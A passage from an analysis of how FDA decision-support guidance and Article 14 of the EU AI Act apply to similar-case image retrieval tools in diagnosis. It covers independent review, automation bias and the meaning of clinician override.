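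The fourth criterion matters for software that finds similar patients from their records. Lamy's breast cancer display, which compares age, tumour size and tumour stage, might pass the first criterion. A display for molecular tumour boards that analyses lists of genetic variants probably would not, because the FDA treats such lists as patterns.

Two of the FDA's examples show what it requires for independent review. In the first, software compares the daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease with those of people of similar age, disease severity and demographics, then lists options for follow-up. The FDA considers this software exempt, provided that it also explains its inputs and method and points out limitations such as missing days. In the second, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. This software does not meet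 the FDA's standard for independent review, partly because the clinician can't find out which variables influenced the recommendation or how the cases were distributed among sites.

A display of five labelled photographs chosen by embedding distance is closer to the mammogram program than to the step-count example. The clinician who sees step counts knows in what respects the other patients are similar, while the dermatologist knows only that a network placed five photographs near her patient's. Her display would fall short of the FDA's recommendations for independent review in several ways.

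| What the FDA recommends telling the clinician | What five labelled photographs provide |
|---|---|
| Which inputs the software used | The patient's photograph, so this is clear |
| Where its data came from, so that she can compare them with her own patients | Usually nothing about hospitals, cameras or the number of cases per diagnosis |
| How the software applied its method to this patient | At most, the order of similarity |
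| How it performed in validation studies | Nothing, unless the manual includes the results |
| What is missing or unexpected | No warning if every past case is a poor match |

The suggested outcome depends on both the past cases shown and how the network selected them, but the doctor can review only the cases. The network may have chosen its five photographs for the colour of the lighting, and she can't see the moles it passed over, some of which might look just as similar to her. A defender of the display could reply that the photographs are themselves the basis of the recommendation, and that she can judge the resemblance herself, as she would if a colleague picked out five old slides without explaining the choice. But she could ask the colleague why they chose those five and not others.

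Adding the missing information would bring a display closer to the FDA's standard but would not show that clinicians can catch its errors, because the criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible. The FDA discusses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, and says that some developers may need to test usability. It also considers independent review unrealistic for urgent decisions, because the clinician has too little time. However, the physicians in the ChestAId experiment were not facing an emergency, and most of them still made errors after receiving wrong advice.

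### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. The Act classes most AI software for diagnosis as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Act covers an AI medical device if European device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. That includes devices in class IIa, such as SEARCH Lung CT.

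The high-risk rules apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, but the EU postponed it in amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). The amendments also set an earlier date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also narrows the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI intended only for purposes such as user assistance or convenience. A company might try to describe its case search that way, but this would probably not help if the search software is itself a medical device, because the Act covers devices as well as their safety components. The argument is more likely to work for a search function inside a larger device, but it would be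 hard to justify calling a function that influences a cancer diagnosis a convenience.

Article 14 may still apply to medical devices in a reduced form. The amendments allow the European Commission to limit particular requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing also points to a proposed revision of device law that would make device law the main framework and give the AI Act only a limited role.

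As the Act stands, similar-case support easily meets the requirement that a clinician be able to override the system. Legally, this means only that she can reject the output, and a dermatologist can always ignore five photographs. The Act does not require her to be good at recognising which suggestions to reject, so a system could comply even if its users followed nearly every wrong one.

Correct interpretation is a more demanding requirement, because the clinician would have to know that the neighbours' vote is not a probability and that even the closest case may differ substantially from her patient's. The maker could explain both in the display and supply a probability corrected for her clinic, but she still would not know why the network found the images similar. Whether this counts as interpreting the output correctly will depend on how regulators apply the phrase. A well-labelled display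 could pass if they ask only that she understand what the ranking means, but most current displays would fall short if she must also be able to tell a clinically relevant match from an accidental one.

Training can make clinicians aware of automation bias, and an on-screen warning can remind them of it. But awareness may not protect them from a persuasive set of cases, because the influence of those cases is hard to notice. The Act also requires logging and monitoring after sale. Those records could eventually show how clinicians respond to wrong suggestions, if manufacturers store the displayed cases with the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis.
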